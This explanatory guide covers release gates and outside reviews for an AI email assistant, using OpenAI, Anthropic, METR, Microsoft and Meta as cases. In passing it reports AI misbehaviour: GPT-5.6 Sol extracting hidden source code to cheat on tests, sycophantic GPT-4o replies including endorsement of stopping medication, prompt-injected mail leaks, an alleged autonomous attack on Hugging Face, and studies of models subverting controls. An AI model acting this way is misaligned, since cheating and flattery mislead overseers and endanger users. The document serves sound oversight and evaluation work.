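The first step is to choose the claims that reviewers will test. OpenAI set out principles for outside assessment in September 2026. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test and that names the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. "The assistant is secure" fails this definition. "With sending switched on, hidden text in incoming mail causes a leak in fewer than 0.1% of attacks" would meet it if the developer also stated its assumptions about attackers.

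A review built around the company's claims can miss important problems. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify and leave out important questions, so investigators should form their own hypotheses and look for evidence. Cotra is writing about the largest models, but the argument also applies to products. For instance, a reviewer who checked only OpenAI's existing tests in April 2025 would have missed the sycophancy too. The email company should therefore leave perhaps a third of the reviewers' time free for whatever they think is worth investigating.

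Next the company freezes the version under review, including the dated model, the hidden instructions, the filters and the actions the feature can take, because a review of any other version may not apply to what users receive. METR tracked versions even when reviewing a document, Anthropic's sabotage report. It reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions separately and promised another review if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinion. The supplier might also alter the rented model during the review, so the firm can repeat a fixed batch of attacks on the first and last days, which would reveal a large change but not a small one.

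Reviewers should start without seeing the company's own list of findings. This costs time, since they will rediscover some of them, but the overlap shows how much both teams may have missed. If the company found n₁ failures, the reviewers found n₂, and m appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is:

Total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose the company has its six findings and the reviewers find five, including three of the same ones. The estimated total is 10, and the two lists together contain 8, so about two remain undiscovered. This method, which ecologists use to count fish, assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate is crude with lists this short, but an overlap of one failure instead of three would be a clear warning that many remain undiscovered.

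The contract should specify how long the reviewers have, what they can see and what happens when they ask for more. A company will refuse such requests less often if its refusals are published, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has a useful clause for this in its agreement with OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides on each request for further access, but Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

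Reviewers' pay should not depend on the result. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors on that basis, though some decline payment. Paying more for a favorable result encourages leniency, while paying for each finding, as bug bounties do, encourages reviewers to exaggerate severity. A flat fee is better than either, though a firm that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be agreeable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Friendships are harder to regulate, but the reviewing firm should at least disclose them, along with any plans to work for the client.

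One person from the company and one external reviewer should grade each finding. If they still disagree after discussion, the record should include both grades. The company may know that a thread is recoverable when the reviewers assumed it was lost, but it also benefits from a grade of S2.

The company then gets time to fix what the reviewers found. Security researchers often wait about 90 days before they publish a flaw in released software, because publication would help attackers while users are still exposed. That reason doesn't apply to a feature nobody uses yet, so the launch can wait for the fix. The same reviewers then test the fixed version with new attacks.

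Many agreements are weakest on publication. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required its written approval before an assessor published anything, and counted the assessor's own results from unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and noted at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Outsiders can't tell whether a company abuses this power, so they can't take the absence of a critical report as good news.

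When Microsoft described Recall's outside review, it did not name the firm or disclose the findings. The email company can publish more at little risk: the reviewers' name, the version and claims they reviewed, the dates of the review, the number of findings in each severity class, and which findings remain open. The reviewers should approve that summary, and they should not need the company's approval for their own.

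### Before the beta or before the launch

A review before the private beta catches design mistakes, such as Recall's insecure storage, while they are still easy to correct. The review also protects people who never joined the beta but whose emails are in a participant's inbox. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining only the final version of a large model, shortly before release, is too late, because some of the worst failures could happen during the developer's internal use and many risks depend on monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, sells a monitoring product and would benefit from more access, but the argument is sound. It also applies to the email company, whose staff have real mail in the product months before the launch.

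A review before the public launch can examine the version that people will get, with all its capabilities, and can draw on what was learned in the beta. But some reassurance comes only after launch. METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewing another Anthropic report, on the risk from automated AI research, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what had emerged since the model's release. That later evidence would not have been available at a release gate, so the same reviewers might have said no then.

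The email company should split the work between the two stages. Before the beta, an outside security engineer spends three or four days checking the design for ways mail could leak even with sending disabled. Suicide-prevention specialists also check the fix for F3, which blocks both stages. The full red-team exercise comes before the launch, when the company wants to switch sending on. A company that can afford only one attack test should also run it before the launch, provided its beta leaves out the powers that could cause S1 harm.

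### Reviews that Google, Apple and the UK government attach to release stages

Sometimes an outside check is required, and when it happens depends on the number or type of users. The details here come from the rules in force in 2025, which all three bodies revise.

Google controls which outside apps can read data from its users' accounts. An app that asks for sensitive data but has not passed Google's verification shows a warning and can reach no more than 100 users. Apps that want the most sensitive data, including the contents of Gmail messages, generally need a yearly security assessment from an approved laboratory if they handle the data on their own servers. The laboratory attests to the result, but Google decides whether to approve the app.

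The invented assistant works on the company's own email service, so these rules would not affect it. If the company also let it read Gmail accounts, the 500-person beta would exceed the cap, and the company would have to complete the outside review before starting it. But the assessment covers general application security, so an app could pass and still follow instructions hidden in a stranger's message.

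Apple reviews an app before outsiders test it and again before its release in the App Store. Up to 100 members of the developer's own team can try a test version without Apple's approval. Before the developer invites even a few outsiders, Apple reviews the first build of each version, and later builds of the same version may get a lighter check. Up to 10,000 outsiders can take part. These reviews cover the build that runs on the phone. If the assistant's model runs on a server, the company or its supplier can replace it without submitting anything to Apple, so Apple's approval doesn't show that the model is still the one its reviewers tried.

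The UK government's procedure is closest to a release gate for this kind of product. Panels of specialists in fields such as user research, design and technology assess many of central government's public online services against the government's 14-point Service Standard. They do this before private beta, before public beta and before the service goes fully live.

Panels rate each service green, amber or red. A green service can proceed. An amber service can also proceed, but the team has to address the panel's concerns within a set period and show that it has done so. A red service stays at its current stage until the team has fixed the problems and returned for reassessment. The government publishes the panels' reports, including unfavourable ones.

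Amber is useful because it lets a service proceed with a minor fault that the team must still fix, but it depends on someone checking later that the team did the work. It would suit F5, the faults in Spanish summaries, during the email company's beta, but not F1, because people's mail could leak before the team fixed the problem. The panels also judge mainly by talking to the team and looking at its evidence. In a few hours they can discover that nobody has measured how often the assistant deletes the wrong thread, but they can't measure it themselves.

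### Embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

The developers of the largest models made more ambitious promises in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links Altman's pledge to alarm over an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face.

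OpenAI's principles followed on September 22. They call for outsiders to examine, among other things, the company's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and the safeguards around its models. Under the principles, developers also get time to fix problems before publication and can request redactions.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees received access comparable to that of staff, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower publication rights.

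OpenAI announced its agreements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and each covers a defined subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
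|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Meant to be ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for six people | A handful of models and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request it for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public material |

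The other two agreements work differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, which seems fair. It may make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent assurance.

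The announced terms provide publicity and, at OpenAI, a route to people who can stop a release, but none of them lets an assessor stop one. Transluce's full, unredacted findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can also take disputes over access or redaction there. This route matters most for models that OpenAI uses only internally, because Transluce may not publish any results on those.

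Redaction can leave readers with little evidence even when the reviewer is free to disclose the redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Cotra argues that outsiders need published evidence to judge the evaluators as well as the company, and by that standard the assessment falls well short.

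The review was more than a formality, however. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this judgment even though its access depends on Anthropic's goodwill.

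Before the terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. The November review weakens the claim that such ties make METR useless as a critic. The point about authority stands, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

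#### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls far short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Outsiders discover which questions to ask through casual conversation, so these limits could affect what assessors find as well as what they publish.

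OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, says OpenAI is giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can request a formal statement about something they heard informally.

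The critics are right about the pledge specifically. Transluce, which has an interest in staying on good terms with its host, says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but he notes that the company presented it as fulfilling a separate commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

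OpenAI's reply is a reasonable defence of starting small. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will better test whether the limits are temporary. The claim that standards are lacking is only partly true, since Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

### What a product team can learn from reviews of the model

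The email company may rent a model that METR or Apollo has examined, but those reviewers look for deception, sabotage and loss of control, mostly during training and internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies rather than particular models, and METR designed the exercise to repeat at intervals rather than follow releases. Neither reviewer tested the email company's hidden instructions, its filters or what happens when the model can send a user's mail, so the model could still leak mail as in F1 even if its supplier had an excellent review.

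Some results from testing a model also apply to products built on it. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR warned that its measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated cheating attempts. A team that builds on a model that cheats should keep the answers to its tests where the model can't reach them, and should not rely on the model's own report of whether it tidied an inbox successfully.

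The team can also ask its supplier whether outside reviewers tested the dated version that customers can rent, and whether they tested it with the same safeguards. It can ask what access the reviewers requested and didn't get, and whether redactions affected their conclusions. A supplier that can't answer these questions has given the team little more than an attestation.

The methods are easier to reuse than the results. OpenAI has had METR stress-test its monitoring. The email company could try a simple version during its beta by staging wrong deletions in test accounts and counting how many the people on duty notice. If they miss 15 of 20, the company should not count its promise of close monitoring as a beta condition that contains F2.

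## Who decides, and what to do when the evidence conflicts

External reviewers can tell a company what they found, but somebody inside the company still has to say yes or no. Five roles go into that decision:

| Role | In the email company | What the role can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ships | The assistant's product manager | Propose a release and a date |
| Tests | Test engineers and the outside red team | Report findings and failure rates |
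| Recommends | The safety lead and the security lead | Advise going ahead, waiting or refusing |
| Decides | The chief operating officer | Accept the residual risk or refuse it |
| Can overrule | The chief executive | Reverse the decision |

In a small company one person may hold several roles, but the person who ships a feature should never decide whether it passes the release gate. A product manager who has promised a date will tend to read doubtful evidence favourably.

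The blocking criteria settle most cases with little input from the decider. For example, the launch is blocked as long as F1 still leaks mail, no matter who is in charge. The roles matter when every test passes but an experienced tester still objects, or when the tests are too small to be conclusive.

### One decider, a committee or a veto for each function

A company can let one person decide, take a vote, or give each function (such as security, privacy or law) a veto. To compare these options, suppose five people review a release. Each independently has a 70% chance of objecting to a release that should not go out and a 10% chance of objecting to a sound one.

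| Arrangement | Stops a bad release | Stops a sound release |
|---|---|---|
| One decider | 70% | 10% |
| Majority of five | 84% | 0.9% |
| A veto for each of the five | 99.8% | 41% |

The committee looks best here because the vetoes would stop two sound releases in five. But this result depends on the assumption that every member can recognise every kind of problem. For F3, the message about suicide, perhaps only the safety lead knows enough to see what is wrong with a reply. The other four would then see good test results and vote to launch, so the majority would never stop the release. With a veto, the safety lead would stop it 70% of the time.

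A committee's typical failure is to outvote the one member who understands the problem. Each member may also assume that someone else has checked. A single decider can't shift responsibility to other members, but may give in to pressure to launch on time or fail to ask the right specialist. A veto keeps a specialist from being overruled but causes delay, and teams that expect a veto may start keeping its holder out of the discussion until late.

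The email company does best when it has one decider and lets a few specialists halt a release over matters in their own field. The decider can lift a halt, but has to answer the objection first. A mistaken objection then delays the release by a few days instead of preventing it.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft divide the roles

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that new legislation increasingly treats companies' written decision rules as a way to hold them to account. It assesses 12 companies on four dimensions, one of which is risk governance.

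Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions. The chief executive or a designee then decides and accepts any residual risk. The board can reverse the decision.

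OpenAI has a single decider, with an advisory group below and a board above. The main strength of this structure is that outsiders know who is accountable. Its weakness is that leaders appoint the group's members and chair, and members serve one-year terms, so anyone who gives leaders unwelcome advice depends on them for reappointment. Leaders can also decide without the group, which OpenAI explains by saying that the group has no power to "filibuster". This prevents advisers from blocking a release by never finishing their review, but it also allows a launch before they have finished. OpenAI does document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so leaders would find it hard to ignore the group in secret. The board's safety committee has also intervened, twice asking for a delay.

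Because the framework covers only the gravest dangers, F3 would never reach the Safety Advisory Group if OpenAI owned the email assistant.

Microsoft reviews far more products. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and the answers automatically determine which requirements apply. Teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 450 cases went to a stricter "Sensitive Uses" review, which applies when use or foreseeable misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. F3 would qualify because of the risk of injury.

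Copilot Cowork, one of the products that went through this stricter review, closely resembles the invented assistant. It carries out tasks in a user's work account, including sending email. Reviewers and Microsoft's attack specialists identified prompt injection, harmful content and inaccuracy as the main risks. The product team ran tests designed for these risks and added safeguards. Microsoft then released Cowork through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and to all customers in June.

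Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. That exception matters for a finding like F1, because a user who asks an assistant to "answer everything in my inbox" may have already approved a reply shaped by an attacker's hidden text.

Microsoft reports that Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" in these tests but gives no figures. In its account of the release, Microsoft also doesn't say who approved it or whether the specialists who examined the product could have blocked it.

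Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to pausing development and deployment of its most capable models if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Experts independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside evaluators. An ordinary product team can copy that last rule with little effort, and it keeps the people who want to ship from choosing whether outsiders check their work.

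### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, exposed a gap in OpenAI's tests. Its release is also an unusually well-documented case of a decision made on conflicting evidence.

OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments to GPT-4o separately and then combines them into one update. The April 2025 update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. A team that tests each change separately therefore also needs to test the combined update.

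The combined model went through four kinds of check. Automated tests measured skills such as maths and coding, as well as chat and personality. Safety tests covered malicious use and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced model designers talked to the model at length, which staff call a "vibe check". A small share of users tried it, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version.

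OpenAI's automated tests and user trial looked good, but some expert testers were uneasy. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI launched despite these vague objections because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched the results for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) cites OpenAI's estimate that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It also collects users' reports of the model's replies, including one that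 endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

Neither favourable result could have revealed the sycophancy, because no test measured it and users can enjoy flattery. Waiting would also have done little harm, because the previous version worked. In a week, testers could have compared old and new replies side by side and perhaps found a way to measure what bothered them.

But one failure doesn't prove that testers' impressions are usually right. In its account, OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If they object to every second release, an objection is only weak evidence of a problem. A company can check how reliable its testers' impressions are by recording them before each launch and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

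OpenAI also did not name the person or body that made the decision, writing "we decided to launch." The Safety Advisory Group probably wasn't involved, since personality changes fall outside the dangers it reviews. Georgetown Law's open questions included what the approval process was and who was accountable.

#### What became of the promises

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems and testers' impressions block a launch, and to explicitly approve a model's behaviour for each launch. It also planned to let users who want to give feedback opt in to an "alpha" phase before some launches, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

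Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The evidence on testing has improved since then. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reported that the main model scored about a third as high as the latest GPT-4o on a sycophancy test. By 2026 the company was also replaying past conversations to predict misbehaviour before a release.

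None of this shows that OpenAI would now hold back a launch because its testers disliked a model. The closest example is its pause of an internal model built for long tasks, but that was a response to failures that had already happened. Outsiders usually don't learn about cancelled releases, so OpenAI may have kept the promise without their knowledge. It could publish how many launches its behaviour reviews delayed each year without describing the models. The promise of an alpha phase is almost impossible to break because it applies only "in some cases".

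### Meta's automated reviews

Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, reported for NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews, according to internal documents. Under this plan, no specialist would be there to raise doubts about most changes, as experts had done at OpenAI before they were overruled.

Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp before it could go out to billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself verifies that it has met those requirements before launch. People still review some projects, including some that involve new risks, but the product team decides whether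 to request a human review.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges its teams partly by how quickly they launch. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. An anonymous former executive expected faster launches with less scrutiny to create more harm. An employee close to the reviews said they were meant to provide a human view of how things can go wrong.

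Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta's answer and the documents can both be right, because most changes to a sensitive product are trivial. But the process then depends on who sorts the trivial changes from the dangerous ones, and Meta gave much of that job to the team that wanted to ship.

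*Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives a more reassuring picture. Sherman, a Meta executive, confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the aim was to write down in advance the parts of a decision that people had already settled. In his hypothetical example, the system would apply data-deletion rules that people had written, and a human would still do the final review. Automation of that kind is an improvement because a program applies a deletion rule every time.

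Neither article shows how much of the work Meta had automated by 2026, or what its audits found. Audits can measure the error rate, but they catch few individual mistakes. If a company automated 10,000 decisions a year and 1% of them missed a serious risk, a random audit of 500 decisions would find about five of the 100 mistakes.

Microsoft's process also starts with a questionnaire, so using one isn't the problem. Microsoft uses the answers to choose which requirements apply, adds quality control, and sends certain kinds of product to specialists whether or not the team wants the review. The email company should do the same, because its product manager could truthfully answer that the assistant "only drafts email" and "gives no health advice", and no questionnaire built on those answers would lead anyone to F3.

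### What NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 require of the decision

Two general standards cover the decision to release, but both leave its substance to the company. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary standard NIST published in 2023, recommends that an organisation determine whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. It also says that executives should take responsibility for decisions about risk and that remaining risks should be documented. If a system presents an unacceptable risk, NIST advises stopping development and deployment until the organisation can manage it.

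NIST doesn't define "unacceptable", because it leaves the tolerance for risk to each organisation. A company could follow the framework and still launch with F1, if its executives had decided in advance to tolerate that many leaks. Microsoft organises its work around NIST's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and adds a separate release step.

Companies can obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001, so its requirements are firmer. The organisation must set criteria for acceptable risk, and designated managers must approve the plan for treating the risks and accept those that remain. The standard's list of controls includes a way for staff to report concerns and a documented deployment plan, with a check before deployment that the system meets the requirements. An auditor can establish that the right manager accepted the risk of F1, but doesn't judge whether accepting it was wise.

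Neither standard gives a tester the power to halt a release or specifies how much an expert's unease should count against a good test result, so the company has to write those rules itself.

### Rules for conflicting evidence

The email company could adopt five rules before testing starts:

- The safety lead, the security lead and any outside specialist the company has hired may halt a release over a matter in their own field, on judgement alone. They record what they saw, with examples, even if they can't yet say what is wrong.
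- A halt lasts five working days, during which they and the test team try to turn the concern into a test.
- The decider may lift a halt only in writing, and only by citing evidence that could have revealed the problem.
- If the concern would be S1, the chief executive has to agree to lift it.
- A good impression never cancels a failed test. Releasing despite a failed criterion takes a waiver, which has its own procedure.

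Under the third rule, nobody at OpenAI could have cited the user trial or the automated tests to dismiss the testers' unease.

The company also needs a default for doubts that remain after the five days. For the largest risks, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating a model as having crossed a danger threshold when the company could not rule it out, even without direct evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, but it was already strengthening its monitoring and security, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that two weeks later, after further tests, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, Astra would have had weaker protection during those two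 weeks.

The email company should not release a feature while a doubt about an S1 harm is unresolved. If the doubt is about an S3 harm, the team can release the feature and monitor it. Because nobody can ever rule out a failure, an anxious specialist could use doubt to block every release. The rules limit this by requiring the specialist to point to something they saw, and nobody can call a new halt over the same concern without new evidence.

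#### Applying the rules to F3

Suppose the company changes the assistant so that it offers a crisis contact whenever a message expresses suicidal intent. Just before the public launch, the team runs 1,200 test messages, and the automatic grader finds no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.25%.

A suicide-prevention specialist then reads some of the replies. Among the replies to 12 messages that only hint at suicide, she finds two in which the assistant made a farewell sound warmer and put a helpline number underneath. The grader passed both because they included the number. She thinks both could do harm, but the product manager points to 1,200 clean results.

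Those results don't rule out her concern, because the grader was checking for something else. She has little evidence herself, since 2 failures in 12 are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 48%. But the company's earlier assumptions imply about 200 messages expressing suicidal intent in each week after launch. If a quarter of them are indirect and the assistant mishandles one in six of those, it will mishandle about eight a week. Even a decider who gives her only a one in four chance of being right should expect two a week on average. Delaying the feature by a week would do little harm by comparison, because people have so far managed without it, so she should call a halt even if she is probably wrong.

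The halt can be limited to drafting, so the company can still launch summaries on time if the other findings allow it. OpenAI similarly wants its Safety Advisory Group to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Specialists will also object more readily when an objection doesn't stop the whole product.

During the five days, she and a second specialist write 150 indirect messages and grade the replies separately. One failure that both recognise would confirm the finding and block drafting until the team fixes it. If they find none, the upper bound for indirect messages is 2%, or about one mishandled message a week. That is still uncomfortable for an S1 harm, so the team should write more messages before restoring drafting.

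The team might instead make the assistant more cautious, so that it stops polishing and offers help at the slightest hint. Microsoft similarly made the filter for its image generator MAI-Image-1 more sensitive to reduce the risk of depicting children in worrying situations, and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. But the email assistant's users draft 20 million messages a week, and a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would show 200,000 helpline notices a week to people who didn't need one. Users might learn to ignore the notices, including the few users who do need them. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce 2,000 unneeded notices a week, which is easier to justify.

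The two specialists may also disagree about whether the replies are harmful. More trials won't resolve that, because the dispute is about what counts as a failure. The decider should ask a third specialist, and keep drafting switched off until the company has a definition of failure that most of the three specialists accept.

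## How to record a gate's state, its exceptions and its reopening

Once a company has decided on a release, other people have to act on the decision, sometimes months later and without having taken part in it. An engineer needs to know whether she may switch sending back on, and a new safety lead needs to know why F2 is still open. Both should be able to look this up in the gate record, the stored account of a gate's state, the evidence, the decision and who made it. Eight states are enough for the email company:

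| State | Meaning | May users have the feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | Nobody has asked for a review | No |
| In review | Testers and reviewers are at work | No |
| Blocked | The feature fails a blocking criterion, or a specialist has called a halt | No |
| Approved with conditions | The feature meets every criterion as long as the listed conditions hold | Yes, within the conditions |
| Approved | The feature meets every criterion for this stage | Yes |
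| Waived | The feature fails a criterion and the company releases it anyway | Yes, until the waiver ends |
| Suspended | A warning sign has appeared since the release | No |
| Expired | The end date has passed, or a change has voided the approval | No |

The last column is most useful when software enforces it, because if only people check, someone will eventually forget. If the program that switches the feature on checks the record first, an expired approval turns the feature off.

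Each change of state needs a named person and some evidence:

| Change | Who may make it | What the record must then contain |
|---|---|---|
| Not started to in review | Product manager | The exact version and the criteria, with the date the team fixed them |
| In review to blocked | Test engineers, or a specialist who calls a halt | The failed criterion, or examples of what the specialist saw |
| Blocked to in review | Product manager after a fix, chief operating officer for a halt | The changed version, or the written answer to the halt |
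| In review to approved | Chief operating officer | A pass on every criterion and every required sign-off |
| In review to approved with conditions | Chief operating officer | The same, plus proof that each condition works |
| Blocked to waived | Chief operating officer | The failed criterion, the reason, the residual risk and an end date |
| Any release to suspended | Anyone on duty | The warning sign |
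| Suspended to its earlier state | Chief operating officer | The cause, the fix and the repeated tests |
| Any release to expired | The tracking software | The date or the change that ended the approval |
| Expired to in review | Product manager | A list of what has changed |

An engineer on night duty can suspend the assistant on a suspicion, and if she is wrong, users go without it for a few hours. But restoring it requires evidence and approval from someone more senior.

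### Conditions and waivers

"Approved with conditions" and "waived" both let people use a feature with known faults, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to use one label for both. The correct label depends on whether the feature meets the gate's criteria. During the beta, the company handles F2, the deletion of wrong threads, by keeping deleted mail and sending each user a weekly list. With these conditions, the feature meets the beta criteria. If the company then launched to 2 million people with F2 unfixed, the launch would be a waiver even with the same precautions, because an S2 finding blocks a public launch.

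Conditions and waivers also need different follow-up. If someone turns off the weekly list, a condition has failed and the beta approval lapses at once. A waiver needs follow-up even if nothing else goes wrong, because the feature already fails a criterion. The important entry is the team's deadline for fixing that failure.

Separate labels also let the company count its waivers. If it has waived the same criterion at four of its last five launches, either the criterion is too strict or managers are ignoring it. Nobody would notice the pattern if the records listed all four as conditional approvals. The UK government's amber rating has this weakness because it covers both services that are acceptable under certain conditions and services that fall short but whose teams have promised to improve them.

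A waiver is easiest to justify when the new release does less harm than the version already in use, for example when it fixes a leak but introduces an S2 fault. This reasoning rarely justifies a waiver for an S1 finding, because the company can usually switch off the dangerous capability instead. The email company therefore allows no waivers for S1 findings.

US federal agencies have a formal waiver system for AI under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on April 3, 2025. The memorandum covers "high-impact" systems, those with significant consequences. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* lists the safeguards these systems need, including testing before deployment, continued monitoring and human oversight. Agencies had 365 days to document that they complied.

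An agency that doesn't comply with the requirements must safely stop using the system, unless its Chief AI Officer waives one or more of them. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the agency must track its waivers centrally, report them to OMB and release them publicly.

This arrangement names one responsible official and gives outsiders reports to read. But AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises the memorandum as telling agencies to prioritise innovation and remove bureaucratic barriers. Those instructions give a Chief AI Officer some reason to grant waivers generously, so the arrangement depends heavily on whether OMB and the public read the reports. The email company could keep a similar central list and send it to its board every quarter, since the chief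 operating officer who grants the waivers shouldn't be the only person who counts them.

### Why silence must not count as approval

A reviewer who doesn't reply may be satisfied, on holiday or unaware of the request. Suppose a release needs four reviewers, each of whom independently overlooks 5% of requests. If the company treats silence as approval, about 19% of its releases (1 − 0.95^4) will go out with at least one review undone, and their records will look the same as those of fully reviewed releases.

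Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, an authority's silence can count as approval, which protects an applicant if the authority never answers. Inside a company, an applicant who gets no answer can call the reviewer or ask for a deputy reviewer.

Chromium is the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Its *Launching Features* says that a new feature for websites needs written approval from three "API owners", who oversee changes that affect web developers. If approvals are still missing after five days and there is no feedback left to answer, developers are advised to contact an owner, but they may not ship in the meantime.

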